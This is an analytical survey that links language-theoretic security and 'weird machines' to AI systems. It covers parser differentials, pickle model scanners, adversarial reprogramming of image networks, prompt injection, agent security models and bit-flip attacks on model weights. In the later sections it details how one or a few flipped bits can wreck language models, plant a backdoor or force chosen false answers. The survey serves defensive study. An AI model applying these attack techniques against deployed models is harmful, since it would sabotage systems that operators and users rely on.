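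Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 security flaws reported between January 2015 and June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimate that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them, about 74%. The other 12 mostly involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. Of the 35 preventable flaws, they attribute 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input or failing to reject it.

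LangSec's own advocates produced these figures by reading each report and judging whether following their advice would have helped. They didn't trace any of the 47 flaws to a language above the deterministic context-free level. The survey therefore supports the advice to separate checking from processing much better than the advice about the Chomsky hierarchy.

### When two parsers disagree

A parser differential occurs when two components read the same input differently. These flaws are hard to find because each component may look fine on its own.

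One of the best-known cases is a series of flaws called Android Master Key. Android used one parser to verify the signature on an app package and another to install it. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, trace one of the flaws to a 16-bit length field. The installer read the field as a number from 0 to 65,535, while the verifier read it as signed, so it took 65,533 as −3. The verifier then looked for the app's contents in the wrong place, where an attacker could put harmless data for it to approve while the installer unpacked something else. Android's developers eventually fixed the problem by using the same parser for both jobs.

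Web certificates, which are used to verify a site's identity, had a similar problem. Some software stores a name together with its length, while other software treats a zero byte as the end of the name. Sassaman and colleagues describe a certificate for a name with a zero byte in the middle. The authority that issued the certificate read the whole name, which belonged to the attacker's site, but a browser stopped at the zero byte and read only the name of a well-known payment company.

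A simple grammar doesn't necessarily prevent such disagreements. Ali and Smith began with a model in which two parsers accept the same valid input but give it different structures. Several of the cases they studied didn't fit this model, because the input was invalid and both parsers accepted it anyway. In 2020, for example, a researcher found that Apple's iOS had several parsers for XML, the format in which it records apps' permissions. The parsers all accepted a certain malformed comment but disagreed about where it ended. Proving two grammars equivalent doesn't prevent this if the code accepts strings outside both.

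### Python's pickle format

Pickle is the Python programming language's built-in format for saving data, and developers often use it to store and share AI models. A pickle file is a short program that rebuilds the saved data when someone loads it. It can also run other code, so Python's documentation warns users never to load a pickle file from an untrusted source, but many do. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) cites a study in which monthly downloads of pickle-based model repositories from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

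Hugging Face runs scanners that look for malicious pickle files. A scanner has to read a file the same way as the software that later loads it, but pickle has no official specification. Python comes with three separate implementations. Two load files, and the third only takes them apart for inspection. All the public scanners Applegate and Kellas know of rely on the third.

Applegate and Kellas built a tool that generates random, well-formed pickle files and gives each one to all three implementations. It records whether each implementation reports an error and, for the two that load files, compares what they have stored in memory at the end. It found 14 discrepancies, all within the first ten minutes of a run. Four were critical because they could let a malicious file pass a scanner and still load on the user's machine. Applegate and Kellas reported their findings to Python's developers,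 who had released fixes for six by the time of publication.

As recently as 2020, Bratus told Farrow that nobody had an effective way to search for parser differentials with randomly generated inputs, so this is progress. But the tool can't show that no differences remain. A security researcher who spent about 60 hours examining the same code by hand also found 14 discrepancies, four of which the tool had missed.

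Pickle would be unsafe even with three identical parsers, because the format is designed partly to run code. A scanner that reads a file perfectly still has to determine whether a program is malicious, and no scanner can do that with certainty for programs in general. A format that stores only numbers and labels would avoid the problem, in line with the rule about using the least powerful language.

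### What correct parsing can't fix

A recogniser checks input when it arrives, but a hardware fault can change the data afterwards. In the attack on Dullien's linked-list server, all nine messages were valid pairs of numbers, so a perfect recogniser would have accepted them all.

Logic errors can also occur when parsing is perfect. A bank's server may read a transfer request correctly but fail to check who owns the account. A parser decides only whether a message is well formed. Sassaman and colleagues separate this from a protocol's other job, deciding whether the message makes sense at that point in the exchange.

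Other flaws arise when a program forwards its input to another system. The surname O'Brien is valid on a web form, but in many database queries an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. If the program pastes the name into a query, the database may read the rest of the name as part of a command. Poll (2018) observes in *LangSec revisited* that LangSec's principles also cover these injection flaws, but that most of its work has gone into eliminating bugs in parsers. Rejecting apostrophes would be the wrong remedy because it would turn away real customers.

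Some programmers hope that memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most accidental memory corruption, will make LangSec unnecessary. Bratus replied to Farrow that such languages stop a program from storing data unsafely but don't determine which data the program should accept. He added that memory safety can even help an attacker, who no longer risks crashing the target with a badly made input.

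### Formats that nobody can simplify

The hardest objection to LangSec is that much of the world's data is already in complicated formats. Strictly limiting input to deterministic context-free languages would rule out length fields, and therefore PNG images, ZIP archives and most network protocols. Even LangSec's supporters disagree about how to classify common formats. Momot and colleagues list Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data, among those that can stay within the limit, while Lucas and colleagues place it outside the context-free languages.

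Lucas and colleagues conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy doesn't describe real formats well. Most length fields have a maximum size, so the number of valid files is finite and a finite automaton could recognise them, but it would need impractically many states. A newer class of languages that includes length fields can be parsed in time proportional to the input's length, which is faster than the best general guarantee Lucas and colleagues give for context-free languages. A format's place in the hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to parse safely.

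The LangSec Workshop (2026) proposes filtering existing formats down to safe subsets, for example by removing features that few people need. Momot and colleagues let programs verify checksums and signatures after parsing, because including those calculations in the grammar would make the parser far too complex. In new designs, people can choose a simple language from the start, as one recent proposal does for messages between AI agents.

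When a format has to stay complicated, developers can replace a handwritten parser with one that comes with a mathematical proof. *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI* (LangSec Workshop, 2025) describes EverParse, which generates such parsers from a description of the format. Writing these descriptions by hand is slow, so a companion tool, 3DGen, uses AI to produce them from existing code and documentation. The proof only guarantees that the parser matches its description. In an abstract for the LangSec Workshop (2026), Julien Vanegue warns of circularity when people derive specifications from the code they want to check. If the old parser accepts something it shouldn't, the new description may allow it too, and the proof won't reveal the mistake.

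## Does the theory of exploits apply to neural networks?

Weird machines and LangSec describe programs that people write line by line. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand, and researchers disagree about how much of the theory applies to neural networks. But Dullien observed that an attacker who controls only a program's input can treat that input as a program, and something similar works on image classifiers.

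### A frame of pixels as a program

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made six image-sorting networks do other jobs without changing any weights. The networks normally sorted images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One new job was to count the white squares in a picture of 36 by 36 pixels. The researchers placed this picture in the middle of a 299 by 299 pixel image and filled the rest with a coloured pattern. Under a fixed code, the first ten ImageNet labels stood for the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

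Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, write the idea as

G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in

where F is the task the network already performs and G is the attacker's task. The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right acts first. So h_in turns an input for the new task into one the network accepts, here by adding the frame, and h_out translates the network's label into an answer.

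Finding the frame is much like training a network, except that the frame's pixels change and the weights stay fixed. An algorithm adjusts these pixels until the network gives the right labels on examples of the new task. The attacker needs full access to the weights to do this, but the same frame then works on every new picture, and they don't have to know the answers in advance.

| New task | Accuracy across the six networks | Accuracy of random guessing |
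|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% | 10% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 95.0% to 97.5% | 10% |
| Reading digits with their pixels shuffled | 96.8% to 97.2% | 10% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 58.6% to 69.1% | 10% |

Shuffling the pixels removes any resemblance between a digit and a photograph, so the networks weren't succeeding just because the new task looked like the old one. Adversarial training, a common defence that trains the network on deliberately misleading images, made almost no difference in the one network tested.

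Reprogramming does need a network in which the frame and the picture interact. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum

v_x · x + v_θ · θ

where x is the picture, θ is the frame and the two v's are the model's weights. The frame contributes the same amount every time. It can push all the answers toward one label, but it can't change how the model processes the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues cite the early work on exploit programming and suggest that their networks behave like weird machines, but they note that the attacker gains no access to the computer that runs the network. The frame also covers more than 98% of the image, so it is hardly a small corruption, although smaller and fainter patterns worked too, with lower accuracy. The attack breaks no obvious guarantee, because the attacker submits an image and receives a label, which is what the service offers. Elsayed and colleagues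 are mostly concerned with theft of computing power, such as using someone else's photo service to solve the puzzles that keep bots from opening accounts. By Dullien's definition, this would be an exploit only if the owner had guaranteed that nobody could use the classifier for anything but its intended task.

### Networks that nobody has trained

Elsayed and colleagues also tried to make networks with random weights read digits. One network reached 93% accuracy, but the other five reached only 10% to 45%. They concluded that the original training matters, though they suspected that the low scores might instead be due to badly scaled random weights.

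Englert and Lazić found that this suspicion was largely right. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them using averages recorded during training. In an untrained network, these layers do nothing by default. Englert and Lazić set the layers' averages using one batch of 50 images of random noise and left the network's weights random. They also blended each digit faintly into the pattern instead of framing the digit with it, which worked better. They tested six networks, a slightly different set from before. The networks classified between 72.0% and 91.8% of the digits correctly, and five of them scored above 88%.

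They also proved that suitable patterns exist for simple two-layer networks with random weights. For a family of two-category tasks, these patterns can bring accuracy as close to 100% as desired if the input is large enough and the network is no wider than its input. In the proof, the pattern suppresses neurons that interfere with the new task and leaves alone those that happen to help. This is a little like Solar Designer's trick of attacking a program with library code it had already loaded, since the attacker only selects from what is there.

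Training can make reprogramming harder. Englert and Lazić proved that after long training on certain neatly separated data, a two-layer network can do no better than chance on some new tasks, whatever pattern the attacker adds.

Random networks can be reprogrammed, which fits poorly with the analogy to weird machines. Nobody intended a random network to do anything, so this can't be explained by a gap between intended and actual behaviour. It seems to come from the flexibility of large nonlinear functions.

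### From attack to ordinary use

Other researchers soon put the technique to legitimate use. Englert and Lazić list projects that reprogrammed existing networks to classify medical images and to predict whether molecules are toxic. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) groups this work with prompting and prompt tuning, two common ways of adapting language models. In prompt tuning, a developer trains a few extra numbers that go into the model along with the text. All three methods redirect a fixed network to a new task by changing its input and, where necessary, how its output is interpreted. The main attraction is that training takes less compute, because the number of values to train depends on the size of the input and not on the size of the model.

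If Ye and colleagues are right, writing a prompt is the same kind of act as computing a frame of pixels. A prompt is easier to produce than a frame and doesn't require access to the weights. It can also describe a huge range of tasks, which raises the question of whether it can describe every task.

### One transformer for every program

There is a theorem about this. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete. The theorem concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It holds that there is a single transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. In symbols,

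readout( generate( π · tokenize(x) ) ) = φ(x)

where φ is the function, x is its input and π is a prompt that depends on φ but not on x. The dot joins two pieces of text. The transformer reads them and generates more text, from which a simple procedure extracts the answer. The transformer stays the same for every function, and so do the procedures for encoding the input and reading the answer.

To prove this, Qiu and colleagues designed a basic computer with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. These instructions are enough to compute anything computable. They wrote the computer's program as a prompt, using only 23 distinct tokens, and built a transformer that executes such prompts.

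The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and writes down each step. This record, known as a chain of thought, serves as its memory, because the transformer can work out from it what the tapes now contain. The record is necessary, since earlier work had shown that transformers without one can't even determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. If an ordinary Turing machine computes a function in t steps, the transformer needs only on the order of t log t steps.

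Qiu and colleagues rule out trivial explanations for the result. A finite transformer can't have memorised every function, since there are infinitely many. A finite prompt can't list the answers either, because there may be infinitely many possible inputs.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't describe any particular trained model. Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's structure and weights to run this one instruction set, and they don't show that training on ordinary text would produce anything similar. Their transformer is also idealised. A transformer scores each earlier token, and theirs attends only to the highest-scoring ones, while real models spread their attention more widely. It also needs more precise arithmetic as a computation gets longer, but real hardware has fixed precision. Its record can grow without limit, whereas a real context window fills up. A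 trained model may follow a long list of instructions correctly for a while and then make a mistake.

Even for the idealised transformer, it isn't obvious what the theorem means for security. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, Gwern's catalogue of systems that turned out to be able to run any program, explains why such discoveries worry security researchers. An attacker who can run a program inside a target can compute what to do next instead of attacking blindly. But the catalogue leaves out systems designed to be Turing-complete, because they aren't surprising. Qiu and colleagues' transformer is one of these. They built it to run prompts as programs, so running one isn't a departure from its intended machine.

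Dullien's objection to using Turing-completeness as a measure of danger applies here too. A transformer that can compute anything can't leak anybody else's data if it has no secrets and can only send text back to the person who wrote the prompt, but a much weaker model with access to a mailbox might. The theorem does imply that no checker can determine for every prompt whether this transformer will ever finish, a limit familiar from LangSec.

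### Commands and data in one channel

Many people who defend the analogy start from the way language models mix instructions with data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares prompt injection to an old weakness in the telephone network. Voices and control signals once travelled on the same line, so callers could send commands by whistling. AT&T removed the weakness by redesigning its switches, and a separate channel for control signals became standard in the 1980s. Schneier groups buffer overflows and database injection with these attacks because in each case a computer treats data as instructions.

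Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, draw a closer parallel between prompt injection and memory corruption. They argue that defenders can't win an arms race without a clear boundary between code and data, and that patching one attack at a time leaves many similar ones available. The lasting remedy for memory errors was to change the environment, for example by using memory-safe languages. They want AI developers to likewise design models for security from the start, instead of adding it through extra training at the end.

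Nobody knows how to make the equivalent change inside a language model. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, Schneier concedes that the telephone network's solution isn't available, because the data a model receives is supposed to affect what it does, which he calls "a feature, not a bug". The parallel with memory corruption is therefore closer in results than in mechanism. A buffer overflow needs a mistake in the code, which a programmer can correct without taking anything away from legitimate users, but a language model that obeys a sentence in an email may have no comparable mistake in its code.

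### Looking at what the model produces

von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, a 2025 research report, take another route. Despite the title, they say little about what happens inside a model and concentrate on what other software does with its output. They pick out two features. One is structured output, where a developer asks the model for data in a fixed format such as JSON, and the other is tool use. A company that hosts models for other businesses told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured output and 33% involved tool calls.

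Both features depend on a parser that reads text written by the model. Von Hippel and Miyazono argue that developers build these parsers piecemeal and often run them without isolating them from the main application. An attacker who can influence the model's output might get it to produce a malformed object that exploits a flaw in the parser. The parser is then the weird machine, and the model only passes hostile input to it. Tools that query databases or run code add the familiar dangers of those systems.

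They propose specifying what the output must look like and checking it before using it. One existing technique goes further and lets the model choose only tokens that keep its output within a given grammar. They also want rules for tools, for example that a database query may never delete anything. Hugo O'Connor's *CBCL* (2026) builds on their argument with a language for messages between agents. Agents can extend the language while using it, but every message, including the extensions, must stay within the deterministic context-free class.

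This is the most straightforward application of LangSec to AI, and much of it would be good advice even if nobody attacked models. But the evidence that attackers exploit such parsers is weak. Von Hippel and Miyazono call their table of tool exploits theoretical and their survey of five startup founders anecdotal. Checking that a request is well formed also doesn't make it safe, since a request to email a confidential file to a stranger can be well formed.

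### Abilities that nobody designed

*LLM Emergent Abilities and Weird Machines* (Rohlf, 2024) compares weird machines with emergent abilities, which are skills that nobody programmed and that appear as developers train larger models on more data. Both involve functions that nobody designed, in systems too large for anyone to assess precisely. Developers discover what a model can do by testing it, and an attacker might find a useful ability first, just as attackers often find a vulnerability in ordinary software before its developers do.

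Rohlf nevertheless calls the comparison "somewhat flawed". Developers welcome emergent abilities as breakthroughs because they are often general and reusable and tend to make a model more useful, whereas programmers see vulnerabilities as mistakes to fix. There are a few exceptions. Gwern describes how players of the game StarCraft used a buffer overflow to build elaborate maps, and the game's maker later had to imitate the bug in updated versions to keep the maps working. Useful unplanned behavior like this is unusual in software but normal in language models, since much of their value lies in tasks their developers never planned for individually.

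The LangSec community hasn't settled the matter either. At the 2026 LangSec Workshop, the organisers asked a panel what "the special connections between LangSec, AI, and emergent execution/weird machines" might be.

### Dullien's terms, one by one

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different parts of an AI system with different parts of the theory. The table applies Dullien's terms to a trained model and to the software around it, such as the code that runs an agent's tools.

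| Dullien's term | In a trained model | In the software around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended machine | No full specification | Rules for which tool calls are valid and permitted |
| Emulator | The weights and the code that does arithmetic with them | The program that calls the model and runs its tools |
| Sane state | Undefined without an intended machine | A state the rules allow |
| Transitory state | Undefined for the same reason | A tool call that the program is partway through carrying out correctly |
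| Weird state | Undefined, unless the original weights serve as the standard | A state that no permitted sequence of steps explains |
| Instructions of the weird machine | Tokens or pixels, which are also the normal input | Malformed or unexpected text from the model or an outsider |
| Exploit | An input that breaks a separately stated guarantee | An input that makes the program break one of its rules |

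Most of the difficulty is in the first row. Dullien's toy server has exactly one correct reply to each message in each state. A language model has a training objective, which scores its output on examples, and its developer may also describe in prose how it should behave, but neither determines the correct response to every possible input. Without a correct response defined for every input, we cannot sort the model's states into sane and weird ones.

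One way around this is to treat the network with the developer's own weights as the intended machine. A flipped bit then clearly leads to a weird state, because memory holds weights that the developer never produced. But this standard treats every flip alike, including the many that have no noticeable effect. It also misses the other two kinds of corruption, which never take the system out of what it counts as a sane state. When a developer trains a model on poisoned documents, the training program may correctly compute the weights that follow from its data. An agent that reads an injected instruction still has intact weights and does its arithmetic correctly.

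The instructions of the weird machine raise a different problem, because a model built to follow instructions is supposed to change what it does in response to text. On Dullien's server, a message does something unplanned only after the memory has become corrupted. If a user asks an assistant to forward a file, forwarding it is the intended operation. If an email contains the same request, the assistant may perform the same operation, which is wrong only because the request didn't come from the user.

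Paykin and colleagues test for an exploit by checking whether legitimate code could have produced the same behaviour. This doesn't solve the problem, because a legitimate user could have asked for the file, so the attack isn't an exploit if only the assistant's behaviour counts. A definition that includes the attack must also depend on where each piece of text came from.

Dullien blames the fragility of linked lists on indirection, an explanation that applies only partly to neural networks. The weights of a typical network contain no addresses, and the software usually processes them in the same order whatever their values. In that respect a network resembles the flat array, which survived a flipped bit. But a flipped bit in the array affects only one stored pair, while changing a single weight can affect every answer the network gives, so the proof for the array doesn't apply to networks.

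The concept of an exploit transfers best, because a security guarantee can be stated in terms of inputs and outputs alone. Dullien's game could be adapted to an email assistant. The defender puts a secret in the mailbox, the attacker sends one email, and the attacker wins if the secret reaches them. We can tell who won without knowing which of the model's internal states were weird. Proving that the attacker can't win is much harder. For the flat array, Dullien could go through every kind of state that a bit flip might lead to, but there is no such list for a language model.

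### Specifying everything except the model

The software around a model can have an intended machine even if the model doesn't. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) represents an agent as a small program, called a plan, together with a model whose behaviour it leaves unspecified. The agent's state includes its position in the plan, its memory, the model's context and any unanswered request. A reference agent follows the plan exactly, while the realistic one may also make calls that an attacker has injected. An injection then shows up as a call, or a piece of code, that the plan doesn't contain. This defines "weird" precisely without requiring an explanation of what happened inside the model.

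*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a security theorem about the program that calls the model. The theorem is a form of noninterference: roughly, changes to untrusted data can't affect the trusted part of the system. A computer has checked the proof, and the theorem covers agents that write their own code. It treats the model's output as unpredictable and places the guarantee in the surrounding program, which can track where each piece of data came from.

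Weird machines also appear here in their original form. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) examines platforms that connect AI models to other services. Users can write short expressions that the platform runs as code, and the platform tries to block dangerous ones with a list of forbidden constructs. Cohen and Fogel argue that whatever the list misses becomes an instruction set for attackers. The list also becomes less complete each time the programming language gains a feature. They recommend listing the allowed constructs instead.

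Cohen and Fogel add two problems to the theory, and neither requires the model to misbehave. First, two components that each work correctly can still form a weird machine when one feeds into the other, so inspecting them separately won't reveal it. Second, each stage gives its input the same level of trust as its own data, so an outsider's text can gain authority that nobody decided to give it as it moves through the system. They call this "trust laundering".

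In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) instead compare AI agents to operating systems. An operating system routinely runs programs that it has no specification for, and limits the damage they can do by controlling which files and devices each one can use. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and concluded that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, but that some of the agents' capabilities are insecure by design. An agent that handles email needs permission to read strangers' messages and to send its own, and checking permissions can't determine whether the user wanted a particular message sent.

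## What can a few flipped bits do to a model's weights?

Flipping a bit in a model's weights changes one number, but the network uses that number on every input. In published tests, one or two flips have made language models with billions of weights output gibberish, and one flip has planted a backdoor in an image classifier. Researchers have also flipped as many as 100,000 randomly chosen bits in image classifiers with no consistent loss of accuracy. The effect depends largely on which bits flip and how the model stores its weights.

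### What each bit is worth

Full-precision models store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold the exponent e, and the other 23 hold a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

For the weight 0.75, s is 0, e is 126 and f is 0.5, which gives 2⁻¹ × 1.5. The highest exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it raises e from 126 to 254 and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

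| Bit flipped in 0.75 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.75000006, a change of 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Most weights in a trained network are between -1 and 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit makes the weight enormous. The other flips in the table shrink the weight, reverse its sign or at most double it, and a flip in the lower fraction bits is no worse than a rounding error.

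Developers usually store language models in shorter formats. The most common is bfloat16, or BF16, which has the same sign and exponent bits as the 32-bit format but only seven fraction bits. A flip can therefore still produce a number near 10³⁸, and a larger share of the bits can do serious harm. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has only five exponent bits. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of an FP16 weight of 0.5, which becomes 32,768 when its highest exponent bit flips.

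Quantisation stores weights in even fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers (INT8). The bits of such an integer are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 4 + 1, and flipping its sign bit adds −128, which gives −123. To recover the weight, the computer multiplies the integer by a scale, typically the largest weight in that part of the model divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and the flip changes a weight from 0.025 to −0.615. The change is large, but the new weight is no larger than others already in the model. No flip in an 8-bit integer can produce a weight anywhere near 10³⁸, and *TFL* notes that this is why attacks on INT8 models typically need more flips.

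### Where a huge number goes

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one weight has become 2.55 × 10³⁸ and its input is 0.1. The product is 2.55 × 10³⁷, and the neuron's other products, perhaps between −10 and 10, no longer affect the sum. The next layer takes this sum as an input, so many of its neurons produce huge numbers too.

The computer records any number above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ as infinity, because it is too large for the format. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Language models have layers that rescale the numbers for each token to a standard overall size. But when one number is vastly larger than the rest, rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing, which erases most of what the model had computed about that token.

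A model full of infinities and NaNs tends to fail visibly. Guo and colleagues ran an older attack on Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, in 32-bit format. After four bit flips, the numbers were so large that the program stopped with an error, although the model's measured accuracy was still 73%.

The damage also spreads from one token to the next, because a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped one exponent bit in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. The flipped bit was in an expert that the model used while reading the question. The reply was gibberish from the start, although its first several tokens never passed through the damaged expert.

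Flipping a sign bit can't create a huge number. If a weight w receives the input x, reversing its sign changes the neuron's sum by −2wx. Flipping a second weight in the same neuron makes the total change

−2(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

which may be smaller than the first change alone. If the two products are 3 and −2, the first flip lowers the sum by 6 and the second raises it again by 4. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with a small filter that detects horizontal edges in images. One flip ruins it, but after two flips it can still find some edges. More flips don't always mean more damage.

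### Breaking a model with one or two flips

Much of this research goes back to 2019, when the targets were image classifiers. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Sanghyun Hong and colleagues showed that flipping exponent bits could severely harm networks with floating-point weights. Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan attacked quantised networks, where a flipped bit cannot make a weight huge. According to Galil and colleagues, 17 flips removed 99.7% of one classifier's accuracy.

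One flipped bit can disable a language model, though language models seemed likely to be sturdier because they can have hundreds of times as many weights and a good deal of redundancy. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights. They only considered flips that kept the weight within the normal range for its layer, so the damage didn't come from enormous numbers. In BF16, one flip reduced every model's score to 0% on both MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and SST-2, a test of whether a model can tell positive text from negative. Before the flip, the models had scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU.

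Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, so a score of 0% almost certainly means that the models had stopped giving answers in the required form rather than choosing wrong ones. Each score rests on 100 questions and is the best of three runs for the attacker. The damage usually carried over to other tasks. Flips that Guo and colleagues chose using MMLU also took two models to 0% on school maths problems, but the same models still scored 32% and 41% on easy science questions, down from 79% and 83%.

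In INT8, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests. But an "8-bit" model usually still contains some 16-bit numbers, because they take up too little memory to be worth converting. When Guo and colleagues included these as possible targets, one flip was enough in all 14.

Choosing the right bit matters far more than flipping many. An earlier attack flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B and left it with 94% accuracy on SST-2. Guo and colleagues reduced the same model's accuracy to 0% with one flip. Their attack requires knowing all the weights and being able to run the model on sample inputs.

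Galil and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and change the stored weights but has no data and can't run the model. Even so, two sign flips took Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0% on 50 competition maths problems. The model offered to help with the solution and then repeated the offer indefinitely. With 27 random sign flips instead, it still scored 70%.

Exponent bits were worse in Galil and colleagues' tests, where one well-chosen flip of a highest exponent bit took each of the three language models to 0%, and a randomly chosen one took Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to 6%. This complicates the finding by Almalky and colleagues that a random flip generally leaves a language model intact. One in 16 bits of a BF16 model is a highest exponent bit, so if most flips there were as destructive as the random one in Qwen3, about one random flip in 16 would wreck the model. Galil and colleagues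 describe such flips as often highly destructive but give a figure only for this one, so the true rate could be much lower.

Image models can fail in stranger ways. After one bit flip, a model that outlines objects still traced a dog accurately but mislabelled it. Another model failed to recognise the dog and detected a bird on its tail.

### Replies that don't end

Some flips mainly make a model's replies longer and leave much of its ability intact. A language model ends a reply by producing a special token, and in mixture-of-experts models a few experts are largely responsible for producing it. A router decides which experts process each token. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the router so that fewer tokens reached those experts. The models often kept writing until they reached the limit, which was 1,024 tokens in most of the tests. A customer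 who pays by the token would pay for the extra tokens.

This attack needed more flips than the other damaging attacks, with three for each expert it targeted for suppression. In Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, 111 flips made replies between 48% and about 5,000% longer, depending on the task. Accuracy at sorting news articles fell only from 84% to 80%. With six flips, replies were 1% to 202% longer. The largest percentages come from tasks where a normal reply is only a few words long, so they make the effect look larger than it is.

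Another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, produced far longer replies, but its accuracy at judging whether text was positive or negative dropped from 92% to 2% in one version of the attack and to 0% in another. The paper's most striking figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off by hand, not from flipping bits.

The attacker chooses this fault in advance, so it narrowly qualifies as targeted control. But the attacker cannot control what the extra text contains, and no trigger limits the fault to particular users or questions.

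### A backdoor from one bit

A backdoor has to leave the model working normally until the trigger appears. Li and colleagues achieved this with a single bit flip in image classifiers with 32-bit weights. Their method relies on multiplication.

Suppose a weight of 0.75 connects a neuron to the output for one category, such as a 90 km/h road sign. On ordinary images the neuron's output is about 0.1, so it adds 0.075 to the score for that category. Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes the weight to 1.5 and the contribution to 0.15, too small a difference to affect many decisions. The attacker computes in advance a faint pattern, called a trigger, that makes this neuron respond strongly. If the trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, the neuron adds 15 to the score instead of the 7.5 it would add without the flip, and that is enough for the category to win.

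Li and colleagues also tested the trigger and the flip separately on small photographs in ten categories. The trigger alone sent 14% of images to the attacker's category, and the flip alone sent 10%, the rate expected by chance. Together they sent 99.96%. Across four sets of images, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered the models' accuracy on normal images by 0.06 percentage points. The researchers carried out the flips on real machines with two generations of memory, DDR3 and DDR4.

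In the largest model, 57,574 of the 768,000 candidate weights would have worked, including at least 30 for every category. The attacker can therefore choose any category, but not any trigger, because the trigger has to match the weight. Earlier backdoor attacks of this kind typically started with a trigger and needed tens or hundreds of flips to make the model respond to it.

Li and colleagues' method is for full-precision models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-bit backdoor for quantised models, so a single flipped bit can still give an attacker control despite the narrower range of 8-bit integers.

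### Choosing what a language model answers

An image classifier picks from a fixed list of categories, so an attacker only has to raise one score to get a chosen answer. A language model produces a series of tokens, so the attacker has to change several choices without spoiling the rest of the text. *TFL*, by the same three researchers as *SBFA*, did this for two questions, one about the first US president and the other about the world's highest mountain.

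They made three models give false answers to both questions. It took three or four flips in Qwen3-8B, seven in a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, and 13 or 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. The exact number depended on whether the model was in BF16 or INT8. The models could still do other tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 81% of a set of school maths problems after four flips, whereas attacks that only cause damage had cut its score almost to zero. The question itself brought out the false answer, without a special trigger.

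The number of flips depended heavily on which false answer the attacker wanted. One flip made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, a real president, but it took eight to make it name "Sakiko", a Japanese first name with no connection to the question. For the mountain, it took three flips to get Chimborazo, a real mountain in Ecuador, and 14 to get the invented "Mount Anon". Making the same model give both "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and reduced its maths score to 60%.

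The loss before any flips, 7.5 for Harrison and 15.4 for Sakiko, helps to explain the difference. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for each token of the answer, or about 1 in 1,800 for Harrison and 1 in 5 million for Sakiko. A few flips can produce an answer that was already slightly plausible, but an arbitrary answer takes more flips, which do more harm to the model's other outputs.

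This is targeted control, but it was shown on only two simple factual questions, so there is little evidence of how well the method would work on longer or more complicated requests.

### Redirecting an agent

*Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies bit-flip attacks to agents. Its attack, Flip-Agent, may flip up to 50 bits in an 8-bit language model. The attacker knows the weights and every stage of the agent's work but can't edit anything the agent reads.

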